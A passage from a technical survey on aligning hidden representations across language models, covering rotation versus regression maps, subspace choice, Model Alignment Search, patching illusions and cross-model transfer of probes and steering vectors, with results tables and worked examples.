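| Mapped, rank 32 | 35.4% |
| Mapped, rank 128 | 47.7% |
| Mapped, rank 256 | 51.2% |
| Mapped, full ridge regression | 58.9% |
| Larger model's own states | 63.4% |

With this much data and a demanding test, every reduction in rank made the map worse. Simpler probes needed fewer directions, but still many. A probe that separates sports news from other news was near chance at rank 4, improved little up to rank 32 and reached 97% at rank 128, compared with 98.6% on the larger model's own states. A probe that separates positive from negative reviews stayed near chance up to rank 16 and reached only about 75% at rank 256, compared with 86.2% on the larger model's own states.

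A binary probe uses a single direction, so a rank-one map that kept that direction could transfer the probe perfectly. These maps needed over a hundred directions because of how they were trained. Minimising total squared error favours directions with a lot of predictable variance, and the directions that distinguish sports from other news, or praise from complaint, apparently have less of it.

The same researcher found that raising the rank barely helped when mapping between two unrelated models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The best low-rank map reached 4.6% next-token accuracy and the full map 4.9%. Both scores were limited by how rarely the two models' own predictions agreed, which was only 10.3% of the time in this test. But the review probe also stayed near chance at every rank, so the rank limit was not the main obstacle. The experiment covered only one related and one unrelated pair,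 so it can't show how general either pattern is.

Csiszárik and colleagues drew a similar conclusion in 2021, that the size of a principal component is a poor guide to how much useful information it holds. Their low-rank stitches performed better when trained on the task than when fitted by least squares at the same rank. But Balogh and Jelasity found that task training can produce states that don't normally occur in the receiving network, so a low-rank stitch may work without identifying the directions the network ordinarily uses.

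Csiszárik and colleagues found that, without a rank limit, rotations gave the same accuracy as least-squares maps in the later layers. These layers therefore seem to differ between the classifiers by little more than a rotation, at least in the directions that matter for the task.

### Rotation against regression in monolingual models

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared rotations with more flexible maps, using much more data per unit than Gabriel and colleagues had. They used the Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on a single language. Their main experiments used versions with 125 million parameters and 768 units per layer. For each of 36 language pairs, they fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences, representing each sentence by a weighted average of its token states, with more weight on later tokens. The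 table shows results for the final layer on held-out sentences.

| Map | Correct retrieval | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.887 | 0.689 |
| Linear map with offset and ridge penalty | 0.814 | 0.439 |
| Small nonlinear network | 0.809 | 0.456 |
| No map | 0.002 | 2.258 |

Rotation had the largest error of the three fitted maps but the best retrieval. Its lead grew when the candidates also included the training sentences, with rotation scoring 0.775 and the linear map 0.663. Overfitting is unlikely to be the main reason the more flexible maps retrieved worse. With 4,000 inputs and 768 units, the formula above gives about 24% excess error for plain least squares, and the ridge penalty should reduce that. The flexible maps also had clearly lower error on the held-out sentences.

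Zhou and colleagues suggest that a rotation works better than regression for retrieval because it preserves angles, which cosine similarity depends on, whereas regression distorts them to reduce squared error. Regression also shrinks each canonical direction by its correlation, so a direction with a correlation of 0.5 is halved, even though it may help to tell similar sentences apart.

Preserving angles is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CCA, which does not preserve them, beat rotations in Achara and colleagues' sentence retrieval. A map can also avoid the shrinkage without preserving the original angles. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a map to let copies of one language model exchange hidden states instead of text. The map whitens the final-layer states, rotates them and then gives them the variances of the model's input space. This is the CCA form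 of least squares with every canonical correlation replaced by 1. Peng and colleagues report that preserving geometry contributed more to performance than any other part of their method. This is only indirect evidence about shrinkage, because the map connects two spaces within one model rather than two separately trained models.

### Is the rotation's error harmless?

The rotation's error is large. At layer 8, where retrieval is close to its best, the error's norm (the square root of its summed squares) is 79 to 93% of the target states' norm for English paired with French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Zhou and colleagues found that the error spreads across more directions than the target states do, with a variance-based effective rank of 147 to 246, compared with 43 to 67 for the target states. Between 88 and 93% of the squared error lies outside the target's ten largest directions, and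 68 to 73% lies outside its fifty largest.

Zhou and colleagues infer that the error does little damage because it falls mostly in directions where the target model's activations vary little. Comparing the error with the signal in the same directions can test part of this inference. Their figures do not include the target's variance along each direction, but a simple curve comes close to their values for French. If the variance of the i-th direction is proportional to i^(−1.2), the effective rank is about 62 and the first 190 directions hold 90% of the variance. Zhou and colleagues report an effective rank of 67 for French, and find that 160 to 200 directions hold 90% of the variance, depending on which of the four languages is used.

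On this curve, the ten largest directions hold about 58% of the target's squared size, and those beyond the fiftieth hold about 22%. Even with the smallest reported error, the rotation does very differently in the two regions:

| Directions of the French model | Share of target | Error, as share of whole target | Error relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest | 58% | 4% | 0.08 |
| Beyond the fiftieth | 22% | 46% | about 2 |

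So the rotation reproduces the main directions well. In the weak directions, its error is twice the signal, the same as for two unrelated sets of states with equal variance. The rotation has apparently found no match there and fills those directions with unrelated content from the English model. Setting them to zero would halve the error. The exact error depends on the assumed curve, but zero would still be the better guess as long as the fifty largest directions hold more than about 54% of the target.

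This would also explain much of the linear map's lower squared error, since regression can shrink what it can't predict towards zero. A full regression therefore acts like a low-rank map that shrinks directions gradually instead of removing them completely, while the rotation keeps every direction at full size.

Whether the unmatched content is harmless depends on whether later layers use those directions, which can't be determined from their low variance alone. The most relevant evidence is a patching experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who gave the English model a prompt about one country's capital and the German model a prompt about another's. They then replaced the German model's states at the country's name with rotated English states, from a chosen layer to the last. They counted the patch as a success if it raised the probability of the German name for the English prompt's capital.

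The rotated states succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for the German model's own states and about 50% for random states with the English model's mean and covariance. Across five target languages, the rotated states succeeded in 66 to 85% of cases, compared with 76 to 98% for the target model's own states. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on whole sentences and never on this task, so these results are good evidence that the rotation carries usable information about which country is meant.

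The experiment is weaker evidence that the German model gives the English model's answer. Zhou and colleagues describe the patch as flipping the prediction, but they count any rise in the donor capital's probability as a success, even if another answer remains more likely. They excluded the unrestricted linear map because it raised the probabilities of both capitals, often favouring the original one. That objection is reasonable, but it compares the two capitals, which is a stricter test than the one used for the rotation's published success rates. The experiment therefore does not show how much better the rotation is at changing behaviour.

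The 85% figure is also higher because it uses the starting layer that worked best for each language. Zhou and colleagues fixed the starting layer at layer 2 when they tested seven kinds of fact between English and German. The table gives success rates for the four with the most examples.

| Fact | German model's own states | Rotated English states | Random states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6% | 79.7% | 48.5% |
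| City to country | 96.2% | 74.7% | 43.3% |
| Country to continent | 87.9% | 53.3% | 5.3% |
| Landmark to city | 76.7% | 60.7% | 38.9% |

The rotated states beat the random ones every time, but fell 16 to 35 points short of the German model's own states. The published confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 870 country-and-capital cases come from only 30 facts, but gaps this wide are unlikely to be noise. On two of the smaller sets, with 56 cases each, however, the rotated states did slightly better than the German model's own, a difference that could be due to chance.

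So some of the rotation's errors matter. The cause may be the unmatched weak directions, the smaller error in the main ones, or the use of a map fitted on sentence averages for the state of a single word. A test could keep the rotated state in the German model's fifty largest directions and change only the rest. If filling the rest with the German model's own values for the donor country closed the gap, the weak directions would clearly matter. If filling them with that model's average values worked better than the rotated content, a rank-50 map would beat the full rotation, and more training data would not remove the reason.

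## Which subspace should be aligned?

The full rotation that Zhou and colleagues fitted matched the target model's strongest directions well but filled the weak ones with unrelated content. That is a reason to align fewer directions, which can be chosen by variance, by correlation across networks or by causal use. Each of these criteria can pick a different direction.

Suppose each of two networks holds three independent quantities:

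- a private signal with variance 90, unrelated to anything in the other network
- the length of the input, with variance 9, which is identical in both networks but affects neither output
- an answer signal with variance 1, which correlates at 0.9 across the networks and alone determines the output

If a map from A to B can use only one direction, the criterion decides what the map can do.

| Criterion | Direction it picks | Share of B's variance explained | Share of B's output variance explained |
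|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Private signal | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation | Input length | 9% | 0% |
| Causal use | Answer signal | 0.8% | 81% |

With two directions, correlation would also find the answer signal, and with three, all the criteria agree. The choice of criterion therefore matters most at low rank.

If two networks give the same answers, and each answer depends on a single quantity at the chosen layer, that quantity must be correlated across the networks. The reverse does not hold, because networks can share a quantity that neither uses.

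### What variance leaves out

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, measured where 27 concepts lie in 17 language models. They defined each concept by word pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and computed its direction as the average difference between the final-layer states for the two words. The unembedding matrix, which converts the final state into predictions, has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. They sorted the directions of the space by how much these vectors, rather than the states, vary along them.

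On average, capturing half of a concept direction's squared length requires directions that cover 93% of the vocabulary's variance, compared with 76% for a random direction. This gap disappears in the two Llama 3.2 models and reverses in OLMoE, but it is clear in most of the other models.

Subtracting paired words could produce this pattern by itself, because it cancels whatever the two words share, including high-variance components. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, which involve no subtraction. Both scored below zero on an index that is zero when a direction's squared length is spread across components in proportion to their variance. But random directions also score below zero. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes averaged −0.185, only slightly below the random directions' average of −0.175.

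The evidence is firmer for the weaker claim that concept directions do not favour the high-variance subspace, but this is still a problem for choosing a subspace by variance. Even a random direction has only about a tenth of its squared length in the highest-variance tenth of the dimensions, so a map restricted to those dimensions would badly distort most concept directions.

Syntax seemed to follow the opposite pattern. Acharya and colleagues trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, using only the leading tenth of the directions or only the last tenth. The table gives the accuracy for five of the eight models.

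| Model | Leading tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.8% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.2% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.7% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.2% | 58.6% |

The leading tenth did better in six of the eight models but worse in the two Qwen 2.5 models. Using 5% or 20% of the directions instead of 10% did not remove this reversal. The result also reversed for Qwen3-4B on Chinese sentences, so the pattern depends on the text as well as the model family. Acharya and colleagues have no explanation for it.

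Probes on the whole space reached 78 to 86%, so using either tenth alone loses much more than any of these differences. Part-of-speech information is spread across the spectrum with a slight tilt that varies between model families. Matching the leading directions of a Llama model to those of a Qwen 2.5 model would therefore pair subspaces with somewhat different contents.

High-variance directions can still matter a lot to the output. When Guda scrambled them while the model was writing, the next token changed in 64% of prompts, even though the state's component along the predicted token's direction was left untouched. But the most destructive intervention was on the remaining low-variance directions, which make up over 99% of the dimensions. Rotating the part of this remainder that changes over time raised the share of broken outputs from under 9% to 92.3%. These results suggest that discarding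 either kind of direction can harm the output, but they don't show which kind matters more per dimension, because the rotated part may have far more dimensions than the high-variance subspace.

### Does each benchmark have its own subspace?

One can also look for directions that distinguish right answers from wrong ones, instead of ranking directions by variance. Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace* for 50 language models from six families, using three sets of exam questions (MMLU, MedQA and AGIEval). For each model and benchmark, they extracted a low-dimensional readout subspace, which a linear classifier uses to pick out correct answers from the model's hidden states.

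Different models had similar subspaces for the same benchmark, with Gram cosine similarity of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Subspaces for different benchmarks were nearly orthogonal, although those for benchmarks with similar demands overlapped somewhat. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, not the model, determines the geometry of the readout.

Principal angles are enough to compare subspaces within one activation space, and they need no matched inputs. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) used them to track how the subspaces for linguistic tasks move during training. Comparing subspaces across models takes more care because the models may have different widths, and the angle between a direction with 2,048 entries and one with 4,096 is undefined.

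A Gram matrix solves this by comparing inputs instead of units. Run both models on the same n questions, and let U_A and U_B be orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. The coordinates of the questions within the subspaces are XU_A and YU_B, and multiplying each by its own transpose gives

G_A = XU_AU_AᵀXᵀ and G_B = YU_BU_BᵀYᵀ.

Both matrices have n rows and n columns, whatever the widths of the models. Each entry says how similar two questions are within the subspace. The cosine between the matrices is

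tr(G_A G_B) / (‖G_A‖ ‖G_B‖),

which is 1 if the two subspaces arrange the questions identically, up to scale. With centred coordinates, this is linear CKA applied to the subspaces alone. For two unrelated k-dimensional subspaces with equal variance in every direction, the expected value is about k/n.

Such comparisons give both models the same questions, which could produce much of the agreement. In a subspace with one direction, if each model's readout correlates at r with the correct answers and the two readouts' errors are unrelated, the readouts correlate with each other at r². The Gram cosine is then r⁴, which reaches 0.87 when r is about 0.97. So two accurate classifiers get a high score because they predict the same labels, even if they reach their answers in very different ways.

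Overfitting would make this worse. A classifier with more units than questions can usually fit the labels perfectly even if the states are noise. Two such classifiers would have a Gram cosine of 1 on the questions used for fitting, and classifiers for different benchmarks would look unrelated. Overfitting is a weaker explanation for the overlap between benchmarks with similar demands, but those benchmarks may also share subject matter or format.

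Random subspaces are an inadequate baseline here because they aren't fitted to the answers. A better test would fit the two models' subspaces on separate sets of questions and compare them on a third. Repeating this with the answers shuffled identically for both models would show how much similarity the fitting creates.

Untrained networks provide another baseline. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, ran 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems and measured how many of a problem's five nearest neighbours were the same in two models. The overlap was 44% for the trained models and 59% for randomly initialised versions of them. Shared inputs and similar architectures can create a lot of similarity without any learning. However, the study compared whole states, not readout subspaces.

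The near-orthogonality between benchmarks has some independent support. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) compared directions for correctness on science questions, biology questions and questions about common misconceptions. It did this separately within each of five models, so the comparison needs no alignment between models. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value. But random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so some of the directions may be weakly related. Noise also lowers the cosine between two estimated directions. Estimating the same benchmark's direction twice, from separate halves of its questions, would show how high the cosine could have been.

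If the result holds, there is no single subspace for "correct answers" that one could align once and use everywhere. A map fitted on medical questions might preserve the difference between right and wrong answers to those questions but lose it for legal ones.

### Shared readouts and their controls

Stronger evidence that models share a readout comes from applying one model's probe to another. In *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), researchers trained probes on video-language models to detect whether the video so far contains enough evidence to answer a question. They used one set of videos to fit a rotation between each pair of models. Because a rotation in a high-dimensional space "aligns almost anything", they also tried several maps that should fail. The table gives the median scores for rank 128.

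| Map between the models | Score |
|---|---|
| Fitted rotation | 0.713 |
| Random rotation of the same rank | 0.496 |
| Rotation fitted to shuffled pairs | 0.501 |
| No map | 0.467 |

The fitted rotation beat the random ones for all 42 ordered pairs of models, and it retained a median of 90% of the score from the target model's own probe. The control with no map was possible only for the 14 pairs with equal widths. The researchers do not claim that the models share a single direction for this property. Their results show that aligned subspaces contain the information, not that either model uses it.

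Usama and Chang tried to measure that difference directly. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and a probe trained on one model was 66% accurate on another. Removing the subspace the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a larger test, so they describe the shared information as having almost no causal role.

Neither half of this argument is very strong. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes transferred only a little information. The 1.5% figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models solved, while the larger test used 224 problems. A model could also represent its chance of being right without using that estimate to produce the answer, in which case removing the estimate should have little effect on the answer. The experiment still illustrates why a successful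 probe is not enough evidence when choosing a subspace by whether the model uses it.

### Model Alignment Search

Choosing directions by whether the network uses them requires changing its state and observing the effect on its behaviour. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this within one network. It learns a rotation that gathers a variable, such as a running count, into a few coordinates, then checks whether swapping those coordinates between two inputs changes the behaviour as swapping the variable should. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends this method to pairs of networks.

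Model Alignment Search (MAS) works as follows:

1. Give each network its own rotation, Q_A or Q_B, together with a single scaling factor. Multiplying a state by this matrix gives rotated coordinates.
2. Choose a mask D that selects the first k rotated coordinates. These should hold the variable of interest, and the remaining coordinates should hold everything else.
3. Run both networks on different inputs. Replace the selected coordinates of the receiving network with those of the source, keep the receiving network's other coordinates, and rotate back.
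4. Let the receiving network continue from the altered state, and compare its output with the counterfactual behaviour, meaning what it should do if only the variable had changed.
5. Adjust the rotations by gradient descent to make the outputs match, without changing either network. Then measure accuracy on new swaps.

If A receives from B, and the networks have equal widths, the altered state is

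h′ = [h_A Q_A(I − D) + h_B Q_B D] Q_A⁻¹.

If the widths differ, one adds zeros or drops unused coordinates, because only the k selected coordinates have to correspond.

Suppose network A has five responses left to produce and network B has two. If B's count is successfully swapped into A, A produces exactly two more responses and stops. Training uses swaps in both directions between the networks, as well as swaps between two inputs to the same network, which help separate the count from unrelated content. The reported score is the accuracy in the worst direction.

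Grant set the size of the mask by hand and tried several values. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had already shown how to learn the mask along with the rotation for a single network, which avoids this search. MAS needs one rotation matrix per network, so comparing 10 networks takes 10 matrices, whereas stitching every pair in both directions takes 90.

### What the number tasks showed

Grant's main experiments used small networks that count. In the basic task, a network receives between 1 and 20 items, followed by a trigger, and must then produce one response per item. Most of the networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one token at a time and carry everything forward in a single state, here with 128 dimensions. Every network was over 99.99% accurate before the comparison.

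As few as four dimensions were enough to transfer the behaviour between GRUs that differed only in their random initialization. Within a single GRU, DAS compressed the behaviour into about the same number of dimensions. Stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map.

The lower rank does not mean that the networks share two dimensions. As the experiment with coloured pixels showed, a stitch can use information in the source network's behavioural null space, the directions that do not affect that network's output. A stitch also replaces the receiving network's whole state, so it only has to produce one adequate state for each behaviour. A MAS swap has to be compatible with the values already in the receiving network's other coordinates, and the same coordinates have to work for both networks. Some of the difference in rank may also come from scoring, because Grant reported only the trained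 direction for stitching but the worst direction for MAS.

Grant compared GRUs with small transformers trained on the same task. Their hidden states were fairly similar by two correlation-based measures, CKA and representational similarity analysis, but MAS transferred little behaviour between them. Earlier work explains the poor transfer by showing that the GRU carries the count forward in its state, while the transformer recomputes it at each step from the earlier tokens. Changing one transformer state leaves those tokens in place, so the network counts them again.

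The low MAS score therefore shows only that this state does not control the transformer's later behaviour. The two networks may still represent numbers in the same way. A version of the method that also swaps the states at all earlier positions is better suited to such cases.

Grant also found the reverse disagreement in the input embeddings of two GRUs, where representational similarity was low although MAS transferred the behaviour well. The similarity was low largely because it was computed with rank correlation. Replacing this with ordinary correlation brought the similarity close to its maximum.

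MAS can also test one variable at a time between networks trained on different tasks. Grant trained some GRUs to give the number of items modulo 4, and others to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. Using DAS, Grant found a count that could be swapped within each kind of network, but it transferred less well between kinds. In another comparison, GRUs did chains of additions and subtractions while tracking how many operations remained. The number of remaining operations aligned well with the count in the basic task, but the running total aligned less well, even when Grant restricted it to the same range of values.

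Grant reads this as evidence that the networks use one kind of number representation for counting and another for arithmetic. However, MAS can rotate a representation and rescale it as a whole, but it cannot stretch some directions more than others or change the spacing between numbers, so two networks could hold the same counts with different spacing and still fail the test. Most of these comparisons also involved only two networks of each type.

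In a larger test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on toxic or non-toxic text. Behaviour transferred better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic one, but non-toxic models matched toxic models about as well as they matched other non-toxic models. All the copies came from the same original model, so the test is weak evidence about models trained separately.

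### Ninety-two dimensions or the whole state

Aligning two networks adds its own errors, so the loss from using only a subspace is easier to see within one model. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in Llama-3-8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

In one task, Tang and colleagues had the model translate English words. Each prompt listed English words with their translations into either French or Spanish, without naming the language, and ended with a new English word. They took the state at this last word in layer 30 of 32 from a prompt with French examples, and patched all or part of it into a run with Spanish examples. They then counted how often the model gave the French translation. Without patching, the model almost never gave it after Spanish examples,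 and gave it 73.0% of the time after French examples.

| Part of the state patched | Dimensions | French answers | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task subspace | 92 | 29.6% | 40.5% |
| Everything else | 4,004 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Whole state | 4,096 | 52.6% | 72.0% |

The 92 dimensions, about 2% of the total, had more than half the effect of the whole state, and the other 98% had almost no effect on their own. But adding the other dimensions to the 92 raised recovery from 40.5% to 72.0%, so they evidently contain something that helps only when the task subspace is also included.

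The size of this loss varies with the test. Tang and colleagues also swapped representations between the two languages and counted how often the output followed the injected language. Swapping the subspace worked in 65.3 to 66.7% of cases, and swapping the whole state worked in 72.0%. By this count the subspace produced over 90% of the full effect, compared with 56% in the patching test, although the interventions look very similar. Tang and colleagues suggest that the subspace carries the choice of language, while finding the right word also depends on other directions.

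For facts such as a country's capital, a 73-dimensional subspace recovered 78.8% of the accuracy lost when the examples were scrambled, and the whole state recovered 98.1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7%. In swaps between facts, random subspaces of the same rank and subspaces from unrelated tasks had almost no effect.

The rest of the state can also affect accuracy, however. Tang and colleagues also took the change that examples produce in a state and added parts of that change to a run without examples. With 12 examples, adding the part in the task subspace gave about 66% accuracy and adding the rest gave 58%, compared with 75% for the full prompt.

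It is also unclear whether the subspace holds the task or only the answer. Tang and colleagues found it in a layer close to the output, by looking for directions in the states that covary with the output vectors of the correct answers. The patched state came from a prompt with the same final word, so it may already have contained the French translation. A stricter test would patch in a state from an English-to-French prompt that ends in a different word. The model should then translate the word in its own prompt if the subspace holds the rule "translate into French", or produce the translation of the other word if it holds the answer.

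Aligning a subspace that represents a rule could be useful on many inputs, while a subspace that holds answers would have to cover the whole vocabulary.

### When a patched subspace misleads

Changing the output by patching a subspace does not prove that the network normally uses that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a patch can work by activating a dormant pathway, which plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

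Suppose a representation has two coordinates, c and m. Let c be 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and suppose later layers ignore c. Let m be 0 on every ordinary input, but suppose later layers would respond to a nonzero value. Patching c from one ordinary input to another doesn't change the output, because later layers ignore c. Patching m doesn't change it either, because m is 0 on both inputs.

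Suppose we now patch the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, taking its value from the state (1, 0), where the concept is present, and inserting it into the state (−1, 0), where it is absent. The result is (0, 1). The patch has turned the difference in c into a value of m, and the output changes as if the network read the concept from this direction, although it never does.

DAS and MAS both search for whatever direction changes the behaviour, so they can find such combinations. This can happen even when the swap is between inputs to the same network, as in the example above. Grant acknowledges that MAS is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, and recommends small subspaces to reduce the risk.

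In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers behind DAS object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, so a test based on it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces. Still, Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching for interpretability but think it needs further evidence, and Wu and colleagues credit them with moving the field forward. Neither side's argument implies that a successful patch is sufficient evidence by itself.

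One check for an illusion is to patch the whole state too. In the example, this would change nothing, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) give the same output. It is suspicious if patching a subspace has more effect than patching the whole state. This check can miss an illusion if the real pathway lies elsewhere in the state, because patching the whole state then works too.

A more informative test is to split the patched subspace into the part that affects later layers and the part that doesn't, then patch only the first. In the example, this leaves m unchanged, and the effect disappears. Another test is to measure how much the states vary along each patched direction on ordinary inputs, since they must vary along any direction the network uses to distinguish those inputs.

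Tang and colleagues' results are unlikely to depend on a dormant pathway, although the doubt about rules and answers remains. They chose their subspace by covariance, which is safer here than searching for directions that affect the output. If the states are centred, a coordinate that never varies has zero covariance with everything, so it cannot enter the subspace. Their whole-state patches also had more effect than their subspace patches.

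Removing a subspace tests whether the network needs it, but a small effect is ambiguous because later layers can reverse the change. Guda rotated the dominant directions by more than 90 degrees at a single early layer, and in most of the models they were back within about a degree of their original orientation by the second-to-last layer. Removing the subspace at every later layer makes this kind of recovery harder.

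Comparisons between networks also need controls for the map, such as random rotations of the same rank and maps fitted to shuffled pairs. For a method like MAS, the random baseline should go through the same training, because a rotation trained to change behaviour is far more likely to find a dormant pathway than an untrained random one. For example, one could train MAS between a working network and an untrained one of the same size. Any behaviour that transferred from the untrained network would show how much MAS can achieve without a learned variable to align.

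## Can a few directions carry behaviour from one model to another?

A steering vector spans a one-dimensional subspace, so moving one between models is the smallest case of subspace alignment. This often works, but in direct comparisons the transferred vector usually has less effect than one computed in the target model itself. Some of the most striking successes also involve behaviour that a prompt can produce. Moving a single vector does not imply that the map between models is low-rank, because several studies use a map between the whole activation spaces to find the vector's counterpart.

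### Two transfer rules

Probes and steering vectors are both directions, but they move between models by different rules. Suppose one regression predicts B's state y from A's state x, and another predicts x from y:

y ≈ xM_AB + b and x ≈ yM_BA + c.

Adding a steering vector v to x changes the predicted y from xM_AB + b to (x + v)M_AB + b. The offset b cancels and the difference is vM_AB, so multiplying a steering vector by the forward map M_AB transfers it to the other model.

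A probe w, also written as a row of numbers, gives a state the score xwᵀ. To apply it in B, we have to express x in terms of y:

xwᵀ ≈ (yM_BA + c)wᵀ = y(wM_BAᵀ)ᵀ + cwᵀ.

B's probe is therefore wM_BAᵀ, so moving a probe from A to B uses the transpose of the map from B to A. The constant cwᵀ shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how the probe ranks inputs.

For example, suppose B's state is A's with the first coordinate doubled. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), while the probe (1, 1) becomes (½, 1), which gives the original score x₁ + x₂ when applied to B's state. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give 4x₁ + x₂ instead.

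If the forward map is a rotation R, the reverse map is R⁻¹ = Rᵀ, whose transpose is R, so both rules give the same vector. With separately fitted regressions, the two rules give different vectors. Mapping from A to B and back with least squares shrinks each canonical variable by the square of its canonical correlation, so the reverse map isn't the inverse of the forward one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues had already used both rules in 2025 to move sparse autoencoders and other tools between models.

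Under either rule, we transfer only one direction, but the map may still need to cover many. If we knew the vector's counterpart in B, a rank-one map would be enough. We could find the counterpart from labelled examples in B, but then we wouldn't need a map. Researchers usually want to avoid collecting those labels, so they often fit the map on general text before choosing a concept. The map then has to be accurate along whatever direction the concept uses.

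### Probes and steering vectors in three models

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured how much each kind of vector loses when it moves by its own rule. They tested truthfulness and positive sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. To see why, suppose one unit carries a concept s plus noise n, and a second unit carries only n. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s, so the best probe is (1, −1). But inputs with and without the concept differ on average only in the first unit, so their mean difference points along (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also change the second unit, which doesn't encode the concept.

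Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes. The best probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. Steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21 to 64% of the mean difference's effect when both disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. Someone who transfers a probe and then steers with it therefore starts with a less effective steering direction than the mean difference.

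Full-width ridge regressions, fitted on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels, moved the directions between models. The table gives the share of the target model's own result that each transferred direction kept. That result is above-chance ranking performance for probes, and the effect of steering with the target's own mean difference for steering.

| Transfer | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
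|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as 80% or more and weak sharing as less than 50%. By these definitions, two cases show strong sharing for both probing and steering, one shows strong sharing for probing only, and nine are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between 50% and 80%.

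The gap is also smaller than it looks in the table. When a probe's ranking score is near the maximum, the probe can lose much of the separation between the two classes while the score barely falls. The transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of that separation, and steering kept a smaller percentage in 9 of the 12 cases. The 12 cases involve only three models, so one model's quirks affect many of them.

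Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which explained 48 to 70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13 to 47% on texts about the two concepts. Choosing a better kind of steering vector doesn't remove the loss. For sentiment, transferred directions between the extremes kept about 62 to 85% of the effect of the target's own directions of that kind. They kept 79 to 120% of the effect of the target's mean difference, but that range is higher because the mean difference steered less well than the target's own directions between the extremes.

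The choice of rule mattered most for Gemma. Probes moved into Gemma with the steering rule kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma with the probe rule did about as badly, at −13% to 7%. The two rules are the same for a rotation, which transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12 cases, the exceptions being the two sentiment probes moved into Gemma. The researchers did not try steering with the rotation.

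A transferred vector can also work when it has a low cosine with the target's own vector, so cosine alone can miss a successful transfer. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's mean difference, yet they produced 72% and 70% of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference was a poor probe for sentiment, so most of its length probably lies along directions that have little to do with it.

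### UNLOCK and the Master Key Hypothesis

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that directions can transfer capabilities such as mathematical reasoning, and not only concepts. Under their Master Key Hypothesis, a capability corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional subspace, and a linear map between such subspaces can carry it to another model. Their method, UNLOCK, needs no labelled answers and no training:

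1. Choose two versions of the source model, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They can be the same model with two different prompts, or a base model and its post-trained version, which has had further training on instructions and reasoning.
2. Run both versions on n questions and subtract their states at the last token. Combine the differences into one vector v, by taking either their mean or their first principal component.
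3. Run the source and target models, both without the behaviour, on the same questions. Stack their states as the rows of X and Y, and keep the top k right singular vectors of each matrix as the columns of V_A and V_B. These are the directions that account for most of the states' squared size.
4. Find the k-by-k matrix C that minimises ‖XV_A C − YV_B‖².
5. Lift the result into the target's full space, which gives v′ = vV_A C V_Bᵀ.
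6. While the target generates text, scale its state to length 1, add αv′/‖v′‖, and restore the original length. Do this at every layer, using a separate vector from the source layer at the same relative depth.

The researchers chose n, k, the strength α and the way of combining differences by searching for the best results on separate development questions.

In the first experiments, v was the difference between a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that asks only for the answer. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

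| Target | Source | Answer-only prompt | Reasoning prompt | Answer-only prompt plus transferred vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 8.0% | 17.9% | 20.1% |
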